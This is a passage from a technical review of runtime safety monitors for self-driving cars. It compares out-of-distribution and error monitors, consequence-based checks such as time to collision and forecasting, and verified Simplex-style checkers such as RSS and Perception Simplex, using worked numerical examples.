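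A small shift in average position can change the false-alarm rate considerably. Suppose a recalibrated camera makes the invented car drive 0.15 m, or one standard deviation, further to the left than before. The monitor's limits are then two standard deviations to the left of the new average and four to the right. False alarms rise from 0.27 to about 2.3 per cent of readings, more than eight times as many. The car can also now move 0.60 m to the right of its new average position before the monitor reacts.

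SelfOracle's results support the same conclusion. With the threshold unchanged, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.6 per cent of windows in the original conditions to 11.9 per cent when Stocco and colleagues varied the light and weather, counting only windows that did not precede a crash or a departure from the road.

Slow changes are easier to see in many images than in one. *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, a 2022 survey by Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, describes a method that records how well an autoencoder reconstructs a batch of images and compares the spread of results with that of the training data. This test can indicate that the baseline needs replacing, but it is too slow to warn of a single hazard because it has to collect a batch first.

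If the monitor continually relearns what is normal from recent driving, a gradual deterioration, such as a car braking slightly later each month, becomes part of the baseline and never raises an alarm. With a fixed baseline, false alarms accumulate as the roads and the car change. Engineers can keep the original baseline as a reference and approve each new one as they would a software update, which requires someone to decide whether the driving it treats as normal is also safe.

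## The view that only errors with consequences on the road count

Neither a fixed baseline nor an updated one shows whether the driving function is correct. Guérin and colleagues therefore argue that a monitor should detect the model's errors and ignore unusual inputs that the model handles correctly. Other researchers would have the monitor ignore errors too, unless the car's resulting motion endangers someone.

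### Looking for the model's errors

An ideal error monitor accepts every input in the model scope, meaning the inputs the model gets right, and rejects all others. If engineers retrain the model, its scope changes, and so does the ideal monitor. An ideal out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor depends only on the training data, so it would be the same for a good network and a bad one trained on the same images.

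To measure the effect of this difference, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known labels to separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures. They tested it with two types of image classifier and 27 sets of unfamiliar pictures. The detector did best in tests with pictures of things outside the classifier's categories, which the classifier always gets wrong. Even in those tests, it missed more than 7 per cent of the classifier's errors in the median run, because those errors occurred on familiar pictures.

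The share of errors caught also depends on how many of the pictures are novel. Suppose a classifier gets 93.7 per cent of familiar pictures right and all novel ones wrong. In a test with 10,000 of each, it makes 10,000 errors on novel pictures and 630 on familiar ones. The perfect detector catches only the errors on novel pictures, which are 94 per cent of the total. If only one picture in 100 is novel, 10,000 pictures produce 100 errors on novel pictures and about 624 on familiar ones, and the detector catches 14 per cent. Driving is probably closer to the second mix.

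### Signs of an error

A monitor in a moving car has no correct answer to compare with, so it has to rely on signs that the model may be wrong. The simplest is the model's own confidence. A classifier typically gives each category a raw score *z*<sub>i</sub> and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>*z*<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>*z*<sub>j</sub></sup>.

The monitor rejects the answer if the highest probability is below a threshold. In case C, where the invented car misreads the lane markings, suppose the raw scores for the tar seam are 4 for "lane marking", 1 for "tar seam" and 0 for "shadow". The probability of a lane marking is then 0.94, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.9 accepts the wrong answer.

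Scores of 14, 11 and 10 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the differences between scores. The energy score, ln Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>*z*<sub>j</sub></sup>, also reflects their overall level, and is 4.1 for the first set and 14.1 for the second. If real paint usually produces values near 14, a value of 4.1 is a reason to distrust the answer.

Box abstraction uses the network's internal features instead. For each category, engineers record the lowest and highest values of each feature across the training examples. These ranges define a box with one dimension per feature. At runtime, the monitor rejects an answer if the input's features fall outside the box for the category the network chose.

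One misclassified training example can make a box much larger. Suppose correctly recognised lane markings have one feature between 2 and 4 and another between 5 and 8, giving a box with an area of 6. If the training data also contain a tar seam at 7 and 3 that the network mistakes for a marking, the area grows to 25. A new seam at 6 and 4 is outside the small box but inside the large one. Guérin and colleagues therefore build the boxes only from examples that the network classifies correctly. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures. Leaving out misclassified pictures raised the average share of errors that a simple box monitor caught from 75 to 77 per cent, with almost no change in the share of its alarms that were correct.

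The boxes do not show what any feature means. The aviation study *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* breaks a network's features into 512 components and separates those that follow the runway's shape from those that follow haze, colour or light. Its monitor needs only 34 of the components to check whether the network has found enough of the runway to be relied on. An assessor can examine 34 components individually. However, the evaluation used an artificial data set.

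Uncertainty estimates often come from several networks trained separately for the same task. If network *k* of *K* predicts a value *μ*<sub>k</sub> with variance *σ*<sub>k</sub>², the combined variance is

*σ*² = (1/*K*) Σ *σ*<sub>k</sub>² + (1/*K*) Σ (*μ*<sub>k</sub> − *μ̄*)²,

where *μ̄* is the average prediction. The first term covers noise that the networks themselves expect, such as blur. The second measures their disagreement, which tends to grow where training data are scarce. If five networks place a lane marking 1.6, 1.7, 1.7, 1.7 and 1.8 m from the car, their predictions have a standard deviation of 0.06 m. If they place it at 0.9, 1.1, 1.7, 1.7 and 2.1 m, the figure is 0.44 m. But when all five mistake the same shining seam for paint, they agree and the estimate is low.

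A monitor can also compare successive frames. If the detected marking jumps 0.9 m sideways in a tenth of a second, that implies a sideways speed of 9 m/s relative to the car, which is implausible for a painted line. This check catches case C if the perception model switches abruptly from the paint to the seam, but not if the seam branches off gradually, because each frame is then consistent with the one before.

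### Errors that endanger nobody

A monitor that detected errors perfectly would still raise needless alarms, because some errors are harmless. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, give the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a lorry and keeps a safe distance from it. Even without such an error, components that each work reliably can cause an accident through the way they interact. A monitor that tracks consequences therefore has to observe the whole car in its surroundings.

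Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) make the same case for robots in general in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*. A delivery drone is less likely to collide with something if it fails to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed than if it misses a nearby tree. They call for measures of uncertainty that reflect the task. Suppose the errors in the invented car's estimate of its sideways gap to another vehicle are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. If the estimated gap is 0.9 m, the probability that there is really no gap is 0.13 per cent. If the estimated gap is 0.3 m, the probability is 16 per cent, although the perception is equally uncertain in both cases.

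Proponents of this view also consider more than single decisions. Engineers train perception models on shuffled pictures from many trips, but a car may spend a whole trip in one kind of weather, so errors occur in clusters. A fallback needs its own check, since a drone that lands because its vision is unreliable must not land on a busy road.

### Time to collision in the invented cases

Time to collision is the simplest measure of consequences. It equals the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which they approach each other, or infinity if their paths do not meet. In the following examples, the monitor classifies a situation as unsafe if this time is below 3 seconds.

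In case A, the open door is 30 m ahead and the car is travelling at 13.9 m/s. If the car drove straight on, it would hit the door in 2.2 seconds, but its planned path goes around the door. The monitor therefore has to predict collisions from the planned path, because using the current heading would trigger an alarm until the car began to move aside.

For case B, suppose traffic has slowed the car to the cyclist's speed of 18 km/h, so the two stay side by side. The gap has shrunk from 1.2 to 0.9 m, and the car is still drifting toward the cyclist at 0.6 m/s. The time to collision is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 seconds.

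In case C, an oncoming car is 70 m away when the drift begins, and both cars are travelling at 50 km/h. They approach each other at 27.8 m/s and meet after 2.5 seconds. A drift of 0.6 m/s closes the sideways gap of 0.9 m in 1.5 seconds, so they collide.

| Event | Driving function wrong? | Time to collision | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: moves aside for a door | no | infinite | safe |
| Case B: drifts towards a cyclist | yes | 1.5 s | unsafe |
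| Case C: drifts towards an oncoming car | yes | 2.5 s | unsafe |
| Same drift as in case C, empty road | yes | infinite | safe |

The last row shows where an error monitor and a monitor of consequences differ. The misread markings are the same as in case C, but there is nobody to hit. Whether "safe" is the right verdict depends on how much of the road ahead is visible. If the road bends after 50 m, a car could appear at any moment, but the calculation includes only vehicles the sensors have already detected.

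Case B also changes if the car overtakes the cyclist at 50 km/h. A 4.5 m car that starts level with the back wheel of a 1.8 m bicycle passes it in about 0.7 seconds, before the drift can close the gap. The time to collision is infinite, but a fixed safe-distance rule would catch this case because the car comes within half a metre of the cyclist.

### Forecasting a violation

Time to collision assumes that everyone carries on as before, but a driving function may correct its own drift or make it worse. Sharifi and colleagues train a model to forecast what it will do. They first turn a safety requirement into a number, for example

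*y*<sub>t</sub> = |*c*<sub>t</sub>| − *c*<sub>max</sub>,

where *c*<sub>t</sub> is the vehicle's distance from the centreline at time *t* and *c*<sub>max</sub> the greatest distance allowed. A value of zero or more is a violation. The forecaster *g* takes the last *k* values of *y*, the last *k* outputs *o* of the learned component and a description *x* of conditions such as the weather. It predicts the next *h* values:

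*ŷ*<sub>t+1:t+h</sub> = *g*(*h*, *y*<sub>t−k:t</sub>, *o*<sub>t−k:t</sub>, *x*).

The monitor raises an alarm if the highest of these is zero or more. It doesn't need access to the network's internals, so it suits carmakers that buy their perception software from a supplier.

The model that Sharifi and colleagues favour is the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network that can combine fixed conditions with changing signals. It predicts several quantiles of the safety measure instead of one value. Training penalises each quantile *q* with the loss

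*q* · max(0, *y* − *ŷ*) + (1 − *q*) · max(0, *ŷ* − *y*).

For *q* = 0.95, the loss is 0.95 for a forecast 1 m too low and 0.05 for one 1 m too high. Training therefore raises the forecast until about 95 per cent of outcomes fall below it.

The chosen quantile acts as the alarm threshold. Suppose a car is 0.3 m off its line and may be at most 0.9 m off. For the next three seconds, the median forecasts are 0.2, 0.1 and 0 m, and the 95 per cent forecasts are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 m. Neither set predicts a violation. The 99.5 per cent forecasts might be 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1 m, so a monitor that uses them would raise an alarm. The percentages apply to each second separately, so the car may exceed at least one of the three 95 per cent forecasts up to 15 per cent of the time.

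The researchers tested the method in simulation on an aircraft taxiing along a runway and a car keeping to a track. They forecast three seconds ahead, which they take as the minimum time a person needs to react at 30 mph (48 km/h). For the aircraft, they simulated 1,996 runs of about 200 seconds each. For the car, they cut 31 laps in different weather into 175 episodes totaling about 51 minutes. On these episodes, the transformer was the least accurate of four models at the median, by a small margin, but the most accurate at the high quantiles, which matter most for warnings.

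The car test is easier than real traffic because a violation means moving 5 m from the centreline, almost to the edge of the track, and no scenario varies the behaviour of other road users. The forecaster was also trained on the earlier parts of runs and tested on the later parts of the same runs, so it was never tested on an entirely new run.

The same study forms a chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Sharifi, 2024), so the study and the chapter count as one piece of evidence. Another chapter uses a driving simulator to search for the boundary of danger, meaning combinations of a traffic scenario and a component's outputs that lie between safe and unsafe. Any component that produced those outputs in that scenario would bring the car close to a violation, so the result should remain usable after engineers retrain the network, as long as the rest of the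 car stays the same.

### From operating conditions to risk

A three-second forecast gives the car time to brake but not to find a parking space. The conditions that make perception unreliable usually change more slowly than that. Suppose the invented car's operational design domain (ODD) requires visibility of at least 244 m, and visibility has fallen from 400 m to 300 m within a minute. At that rate, the car will leave its ODD in about 34 seconds, which may be enough time to turn into a side street and stop.

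Engineers still have to decide which conditions matter and where the limits are. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) derives both from hazards for an automated parking system. The method starts with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and uses a fault tree to trace it back through the events that could cause it. Each event depends on measurable conditions, such as fog, lighting and the angle of the sun for detection, or speed and the road surface for braking.

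A decision tree then learns limits for these conditions from simulated runs. The learned rules are short enough to read. Two of the published rules contradict each other at 60 km/h in light rain. Under otherwise identical conditions, one places any speed above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD, while the other places speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if there is no more than 1.84 cm of rain an hour. An engineer can find such a mistake much more easily in a list of rules than in a neural network.

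The conditions are also inputs to a Bayesian network, a graph of events and the probabilities that connect them. While the car drives, the network combines current measurements with the uncertainty of the model and its data to estimate how likely the detector is to work correctly, and how certain that estimate is. In an invented example, there is a 70 per cent chance that the car is in fog, and the detector misses 8 per cent of pedestrians in fog and 1 per cent otherwise. The probability of a miss is then 0.7 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 5.9 per cent. If a miss leads to a collision half the time at 50 km/h but one time in 20 at walking pace, slowing from 50 km/h to walking pace reduces the risk per pedestrian in the car's path from about 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent, with the same detector.

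Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, learn the connection between conditions and errors as fuzzy rules, which apply to a situation by degrees. Their method groups pictures taken in similar conditions and represents each group *k* by a typical example *p*<sub>k</sub>. Conditions *o* belong to the group to the degree

*μ*<sub>k</sub>(*o*) = 1 / (1 + ‖*o* − *p*<sub>k</sub>‖² / *σ*<sub>k</sub>²),

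where *σ*<sub>k</sub> measures how widely the group is spread. The degree is 1 for the typical example, 0.5 at a distance of *σ*<sub>k</sub> and 0.1 at three times that distance. Each group has a rule that predicts whether the object detector will make a mistake. From about 6,000 real street pictures, the method learned ten groups. Two of them predict mistakes, one typified by a dark picture of a city street on a clear night and the other by an overcast city street in daytime.

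Salvi and colleagues connect mistakes with danger by considering a stopped car ahead. They count a missed detection as hazardous if the car is within a marked region in front of the vehicle. In their safety case, they assume a stopped car every 500 m, a speed of 40 km/h and a miss rate of 23 per cent, and they treat each miss as a crash, which gives about 18 crashes an hour. They intend this as a cautious upper limit because, by their description, the tracking software loses the car only after nine misses in a row, and a crash follows after five more.

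If misses in successive frames were independent, 14 in a row would happen about once in 770 million encounters. But misses, like false alarms, tend to persist from one frame to the next, so the true rate lies somewhere in a range that spans a factor of more than 100 million, and single pictures cannot narrow that range. Similarly, the rules can identify dark streets as a problem, but not the particular car that the detector has just missed. In the researchers' own test, the monitor caught none of the hazardous misses.

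### Two questions in the dependability cage

The dependability cage uses one monitor to check whether the car is in an environment that its developers considered, and another to check whether the driving function is behaving correctly. The Volkswagen that stopped for a person lying in its path carries a later version of this design. The invented cases show why both checks are useful, again assuming that the training data include seams like those in case C but no opening doors.

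| | Behaviour correct | Behaviour incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Environment known** | Case D: drives as usual | Cases B and C: drifts towards a cyclist or an oncoming car |
| **Environment unknown** | Case A: moves aside for a door | Fails to recognise a construction worker in yellow |

A designer could have the car keep driving for the cases in the left-hand column, recording case A for the developers, and trigger a fallback only for those in the right-hand column.

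In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) build the second monitor for perception. One network detects objects in camera images, and another detects them in data from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The monitor compares the two lists of objects only inside a zone around the car that depends on the car's speed, steering and size. The researchers tested this with a model car in a laboratory and evaluated it qualitatively.

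The zone lets the check take consequences into account. If it covers the car's stopping distance, assuming a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², it extends 23 m at 50 km/h and 10 m at 30 km/h. A disagreement about an object 20 m ahead then matters only at the higher speed. However, such a zone is too short for oncoming traffic. In case C, the other car would enter it only 0.8 seconds before the crash.

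### Missing truth and simulated danger

The monitor in the cage checks whether two sensors agree, but both can be wrong. Error monitors generally face this problem because the correct answer is available in a labelled test but not on the road. Guérin and colleagues acknowledge that OOD detection and error detection often use the same algorithms and differ in how researchers evaluate them. A box monitor, for example, measures similarity to training examples whether engineers use it to detect OOD inputs or errors. Guérin and colleagues' proposal improves how engineers choose between monitors and set thresholds, but the labelled errors available to them limit how good those choices can be.

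Judging consequences requires even more information. The forecaster needs the vehicle's actual distance from the centreline, which a simulator supplies exactly. If the invented car calculates that distance from the lane markings it has misread in case C, the result stays close to zero throughout the drift, and the forecast may indicate no danger until the crash. Time to collision, like the gap rule derived from hazard analysis, fails if the low sun hides the oncoming car. A monitor can classify a missed bird as harmless and respond to a missed tree only if another sensor has detected them.

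An error without consequences can also be worth some kind of alarm. The drift on the empty road reveals the same weakness that causes a crash in case C. If a monitor discards such errors, its developers lose the evidence that is easiest to get. They can avoid this by having the car record all suspected errors and react only to dangerous ones, as in the cage.

The last difficulty is that the forecaster, the search for the boundary of danger and the parking system's limits all rely on simulated violations. A simulator may not reproduce the way wet tar shines in low sun. Danger is also far more common in simulation than on the road. In the car study, about a third of the test episodes contained a violation.

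Sinha and colleagues call such a change in frequency label shift, in which dangerous and harmless situations each look the same as before but occur in different proportions. Suppose a third of the episodes in a forecaster's training data are dangerous, but only one in 10,000 is dangerous on real roads. The odds of danger before any warning are then about 5,000 times lower than in training. If the forecaster gives a 50 per cent probability of a violation, the correct figure is about 0.02 per cent. Engineers can make this correction if they know how often violations really occur, but for a new driving function that rate is one of the things they are trying to find out.

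## The view that a simple, verified checker should have the last word

A forecaster trained on simulated violations and a nominal model trained on ordinary driving are both learned components. Engineers who rely on either one to catch the driving function's errors have to show that it works, although they have no complete specification for it and cannot test every input. On the fourth view, a learned monitor therefore needs as much assurance as the software it monitors, and a component simple enough to verify should make the final decision.

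Verifying the networks themselves is not currently a realistic alternative. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Perception Simplex* that checking even simple properties of a neural network is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every large network. Existing proofs cover only small sets of inputs.

Adding a second driving function doesn't solve the problem either. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) explains that a duplicate may keep the car running after a breakdown, but it needs its own assurance and can fail for the same reason as the original. If the two disagree, it is unclear which one the car should follow. The same difficulty arises when a learned monitor contradicts a learned driving function.

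A separate checker also makes updates easier. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua note in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) that a manufacturer relying on test mileage would have to start testing again after changing a single line of the planning code. A proof about the checker remains valid when engineers retrain the driving function, as long as the checker and its assumptions stay the same.

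### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered this approach for control systems under the name Simplex. A complex controller does the job well, but engineers cannot verify it, so Simplex adds a safety controller that can do much less but that they can verify. Decision logic monitors the system's state and determines which controller acts.

To determine how long the decision logic can wait, engineers work out the recoverable region in advance. This region contains all the states from which the safety controller can still keep the system safe. Under the definition in *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), the system must start inside the region, and from every state in it the safety controller must have an action that keeps the system there.

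Suppose the invented car approaches a broken-down lorry and its safety controller can only brake. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier for the dependability cage (0.5 seconds and 6 m/s²), a speed *v* and a distance *d* are in the recoverable region if

*d* ≥ 0.5*v* + *v*² / 12.

At 50 km/h, the minimum is again 23 m. If the decision logic runs ten times a second, the car travels another 1.4 m between checks, so the safety controller has to take over while at least 24.4 m remain. Until then, the complex controller can brake gently, change lanes or do something no driver has ever done, because the decision logic checks only the distance.

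Engineers also call this division of labour the doer/checker pattern. The driving function is the doer, and the checker has the high integrity level. The pattern relies on the decomposition that ISO 26262 allows for sufficiently independent components. In a driverless car, a safety controller must take over after a veto, so that controller needs the same high integrity level as the checker.

### A supervisor for automated cars

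Törngren and colleagues adapt Simplex to cars that drive without constant human supervision. A nominal channel does all the ordinary driving. A supervisor channel has its own sensors, a simplified model of the surroundings and a few safety manoeuvres, such as an emergency stop or a move to the side of the road. One part of the supervisor checks for critical errors and operates the switch between the channels. Another continuously plans safety manoeuvres so that one is ready when the switch happens.

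The supervisor can fail too. In one version of the design it sends the nominal channel a regular "live signal". If the signal stops, the nominal channel takes the car to a minimal risk condition.

Two sets of constraints determine when the supervisor takes over. Internal constraints concern the state of the nominal channel, for example its own error reports or a difference between the path it planned and the path the car follows. External constraints concern the traffic situation *m*, in which the estimated risk over the next Δ*t* seconds must stay below a limit:

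*R̂*(*m*, Δ*t*) < *R*<sub>max</sub>.

If another driver causes the danger, the nominal channel should respond first, and the supervisor intervenes only if it does not.

In case C, the hypothetical car misreads the lane markings but follows its planned path exactly. Because the error is in the plan, comparing the planned and actual paths does not reveal it. The supervisor could catch the drift by checking an external constraint, provided that its own sensors locate the oncoming car.

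But Törngren and colleagues are least certain about how their design should handle misperception. They make the supervisor responsible for hardware faults and software bugs in the nominal channel, and leave performance limitations for further investigation. Simpler, more cautious perception might catch some misperceptions, but it could also create hazards by reacting to objects that aren't there. They describe the problem and propose an architecture without testing it. One of their main lessons is that the safety constraints are difficult to formulate.

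### A safe distance with a proof

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, supplies such constraints. It translates the legal duty to take reasonable care into minimum distances and required responses. It aims to ensure that the car never *causes* a crash. Nobody can guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a motorway cannot prevent the cars beside it from steering into it.

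The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. In the worst case, that car brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates until it responds and then brakes only moderately. The minimum safe distance is

*d*<sub>min</sub> = *v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *ρa*)² / (2*b*<sub>r</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>² / (2*b*<sub>f</sub>),

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the response time, *a* the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, *b*<sub>r</sub> the least braking it will then apply, and *b*<sub>f</sub> the hardest braking of the front car.

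Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b*<sub>r</sub> = 4 m/s² and *b*<sub>f</sub> = 8 m/s². The terms are then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, which gives 40.4 m, or about two seconds of driving. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| none | 40.4 m |
| response time of 1 s | 56.5 m |
| own braking of 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |
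| front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| front car could stop instantly | 65.4 m |

When the distance falls below the minimum, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response. It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b*<sub>r</sub> or harder until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the one in front. The proof starts from a safe moment and shows that the car reaches the next safe moment without a collision, however often the distance becomes unsafe in between. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) builds formal models of these rules and states safety theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and cars approaching each other.

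The theorem holds only if the front car neither reverses nor brakes harder than assumed. If the rear car leaves a gap of 40.4 m, calculated for front-car braking of 8 m/s², but the front car brakes at 10 m/s² and everything else is as bad as the formula allows, the rear car hits it at about 23 km/h without having broken a rule. Assuming harder braking would prevent this, but would also make the car leave gaps that obstruct normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must take into account in a set of common scenarios, such as how hard they may brake or accelerate, but it does not set the values.

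For cars approaching each other in the same lane, RSS adds the two stopping distances. If both travel at 50 km/h and brake at 4 m/s² after the same response time as before, the minimum safe distance is 69.8 m. In case C, the oncoming car is 70 m away when the drift begins, so the distance along the road becomes unsafe almost at once. But oncoming cars come this close on every two-way street, so RSS treats the situation as dangerous only if the sideways distance is also too small.

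### The checker also has to perceive the road

The main objection to this view is that the RSS formulas take positions and speeds as given. Like the gap rule derived from hazard analysis, they fail if perception supplies the wrong values.

In case C, even a correct position for the oncoming car may not be enough. RSS measures sideways movement relative to the lane, so that a car following a bend does not count as moving sideways. If the checker takes the lane from the misread markings, the invented car appears to be driving straight and the oncoming car drifting towards it.

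Perception Simplex answers the objection by giving the checker a much easier perception task. Bansal and colleagues looked at four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three, the driving software had not detected an obstacle in the car's path. In the fourth, it had repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her. A car can avoid a collision without identifying the obstacle, as long as it detects where the obstacle is. The obstacle's exact height matters only if the car might be able to drive under it. Underestimating the distance makes the car overcautious, so only overestimates need a strict limit.

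An existing algorithm called Depth Clustering can do this with lidar. The sensor has a vertical stack of lasers, and the algorithm calculates the slope between the points that neighbouring beams hit. On a flat road the slope is close to zero, but it rises steeply at the back of a car. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one point to the next, the algorithm treats the new point as part of an obstacle.

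These steps are plain geometry, so the researchers can prove which obstacles the algorithm must separate from the ground. The result is roughly a straight line. At distance *x*, the guarantee covers every obstacle of height *y* ≥ *kx* + *c*, where *k* and *c* depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. The distance at which detection is certain then limits the speed:

*v*<sub>safe</sub> = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*,

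where *a* is the car's deceleration, *L* the computing delay and *D* the distance available for stopping.

In the researchers' simulation, the lidar has a range of 100 m, but the guarantee extends to only about 21 m for the back of a saloon car, which is 0.75 m high. With *a* = 7.5 m/s² and *L* = 0.01 s, the speed limit is 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. The measured worst-case delays of the checker's components add up to 0.048 s, which would lower the limit to 17.4 m/s. A person lying on the road is much lower than 0.75 m, so a guarantee that covers them requires a lower speed.

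The decision logic compares the obstacles detected by the checker with those detected by the driving function. If the checker has detected an obstacle that the driving function has not, and the car could hit it before stopping, the checker applies the brakes. Otherwise it does nothing.

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes of real driving containing 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. Automatic scoring counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split into parts, so by their count it missed none. That is a good result, but the researchers were judging their own system, and many of the obstacles are probably the same vehicle in successive frames.

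They also ran 2,400 simulations with a stationary vehicle ahead. Below the speed limit, a car whose driving function failed to detect the vehicle did as well as one that braked from the start. Above the limit, the car that missed it collided more often.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that stand still or move away, and braking is the only response. The researchers' rule of thumb is that haze reduces the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog reduces it to a hundredth. In haze, the simulated car's speed limit would fall to about 44 km/h. In dense fog, the range would be 1 m, but the lowest beam reaches the ground 3.9 m away, so there would be no guarantee.

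The checker would brake for a construction worker in yellow who is standing in the lane, because clothing does not affect the geometry. In this design, however, the checker has the last word only on whether an obstacle exists. It would not intervene in case B or C if the driving function has detected the cyclist and the oncoming car, even though the driving function is steering towards them. Bansal and colleagues accept this restriction. In their example, a deer jumps in front of the car and the checker brakes, but it releases the brakes once the driving function has detected the deer, even if the car then hits it. Hitting the deer may be better than swerving into traffic, and the checker cannot judge that.

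### Learned outputs inside the checker

A checker that detects obstacles but not lanes also brakes for objects beside the road. Synergistic Simplex, from a group that again includes Sha, tries to reduce these needless stops by letting the checker use some of the driving function's learned outputs. Simplex designs have traditionally avoided this because an error in the learned part could then disable the checker meant to catch it.

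Bansal and colleagues draw the driving software as a graph, with an arrow from each function to every function that depends on it. Whether the checker may use a function's output depends on where that function stands relative to the obstacle detector that the checker guards:

- If no path of arrows connects the two in either direction, the checker may use the output. Lane detection is their example.
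- If the obstacle detector depends on the function, the checker may not use it, because one error could then corrupt both the detector and the checker.
- If the function depends on the obstacle detector, the design also excludes it, since the arrows would form a loop that the proof doesn't cover.

Under the first condition, the car keeps its guarantee against a failure of obstacle detection alone. The guarantee never covered a simultaneous failure of lane detection, but the risk in that event increases. Suppose both have failed, the lane error leads to an unsafe action with probability 0.2, the missed obstacle does so with probability 0.5, and the lane error also misleads the checker with probability 0.5. The overall probability of an unsafe action is then 0.6 with no checker, 0.2 with Perception Simplex and 0.4 with Synergistic Simplex.

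The researchers measured the benefit in a driving simulator, with a stationary obstacle that the driving function had missed. Each entry covers ten runs.

| | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in a neighbouring lane |
|---|---|---|
| Driving function alone | 10 collisions | 10 routes completed |
| Perception Simplex | 10 safe stops | 1 route completed |
| Synergistic Simplex | 10 safe stops | 7 routes completed |

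No car hit the obstacle in the neighbouring lane. With lane information, the checker usually released the accelerator there instead of braking hard. The completed routes still took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the driving function alone. There was no other traffic, and ten runs are few, although a difference as large as that between 1 and 7 would arise by chance only about once in 50 such comparisons.

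If the driving function proposes an unsafe action, the checker can also send the constraint that the action violates back to the driving function and request a new plan, braking only if that plan fails as well. In a separate simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane, because the planner sometimes changed lanes early enough.

Lane detection is an awkward choice for the invented car because its problem in case C is a lane error. The researchers assume that lane detection is correct, arguing that a car with the wrong lanes is in danger with or without their checker. That is true, but a checker might notice the error if it had its own source of lane information, which it cannot do if it uses the driving function's lanes. The condition also covers only information flow between functions. In the test, both outputs came from one end-to-end network using the same camera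 and lidar data, so low sun could spoil both at once.

### Pairings in production cars

Carmakers have begun to combine learned and conventional software in a similar way. NVIDIA describes its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end AI stack that does the core driving, alongside a "parallel classical safety stack" that adds redundancy and guardrails. In another post, NVIDIA says the redundancy also covers sensing, planning and execution. The CLA's system is Level 2, so a human driver must supervise it. In *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, Soares also describes parallel end-to-end and classical stacks for the new S-Class, which is meant to support future robotaxis.

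These are company announcements, and the CLA post does not specify which stack prevails when the two disagree. Constellation Research reports that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" as part of the full system, along with the learned model Alpamayo and the classical software. If the evaluator chooses between the two stacks, it has the role of the decision logic in Simplex, and its own assurance becomes critical. Calling the second stack "classical" doesn't establish that it is verifiable, because conventional driving software often uses neural networks to detect objects. Törngren and colleagues found a similar gap in safety reports by General Motors and Waymo, which described duplicated and diverse systems but gave little detail on how the cars resolve inconsistencies between them.

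### What is left for a learned nominal model

A learned nominal model can still be useful beside a verified checker, as long as no safety claim depends on its alarms. For example, its alarms can be used to slow the car early. If an alarm slows the example car from 50 to 40 km/h, the stopping distance falls from 23 to 16 m, and the driving function has more time to resolve the situation before the checker has to brake. If the model fails to raise an alarm, the checker's guarantee is unchanged.

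False alarms then make the trip slower and less comfortable. If a false alarm occurred every 37 seconds, as in the three-sigma example, and the car slowed down for ten seconds each time, it would spend about a quarter of the trip below its normal speed.

Developers can also use a nominal model to collect data, as in the dependability cage. The checker records only near-collisions, but the model can flag an unusual object, such as a carnival float, even when the car handled it well.

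A nominal model might also detect that the checker's assumptions no longer hold, for example because fog has changed the pattern of lidar returns. Lowering the speed limit would then be sensible. But if the proof of safe stopping depends on the model detecting the fog, engineers have to verify the learned model as well.

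## Whether flagged deviations coincide with danger: the experiments

Departures from normal driving are a useful warning of danger only if a monitor that looks for them flags a much larger share of dangerous situations than of safe ones. Researchers have measured both shares, mostly on still images and recorded drives. All the tests in which an alarm could change what the car did took place in simulation.

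### Three yardsticks

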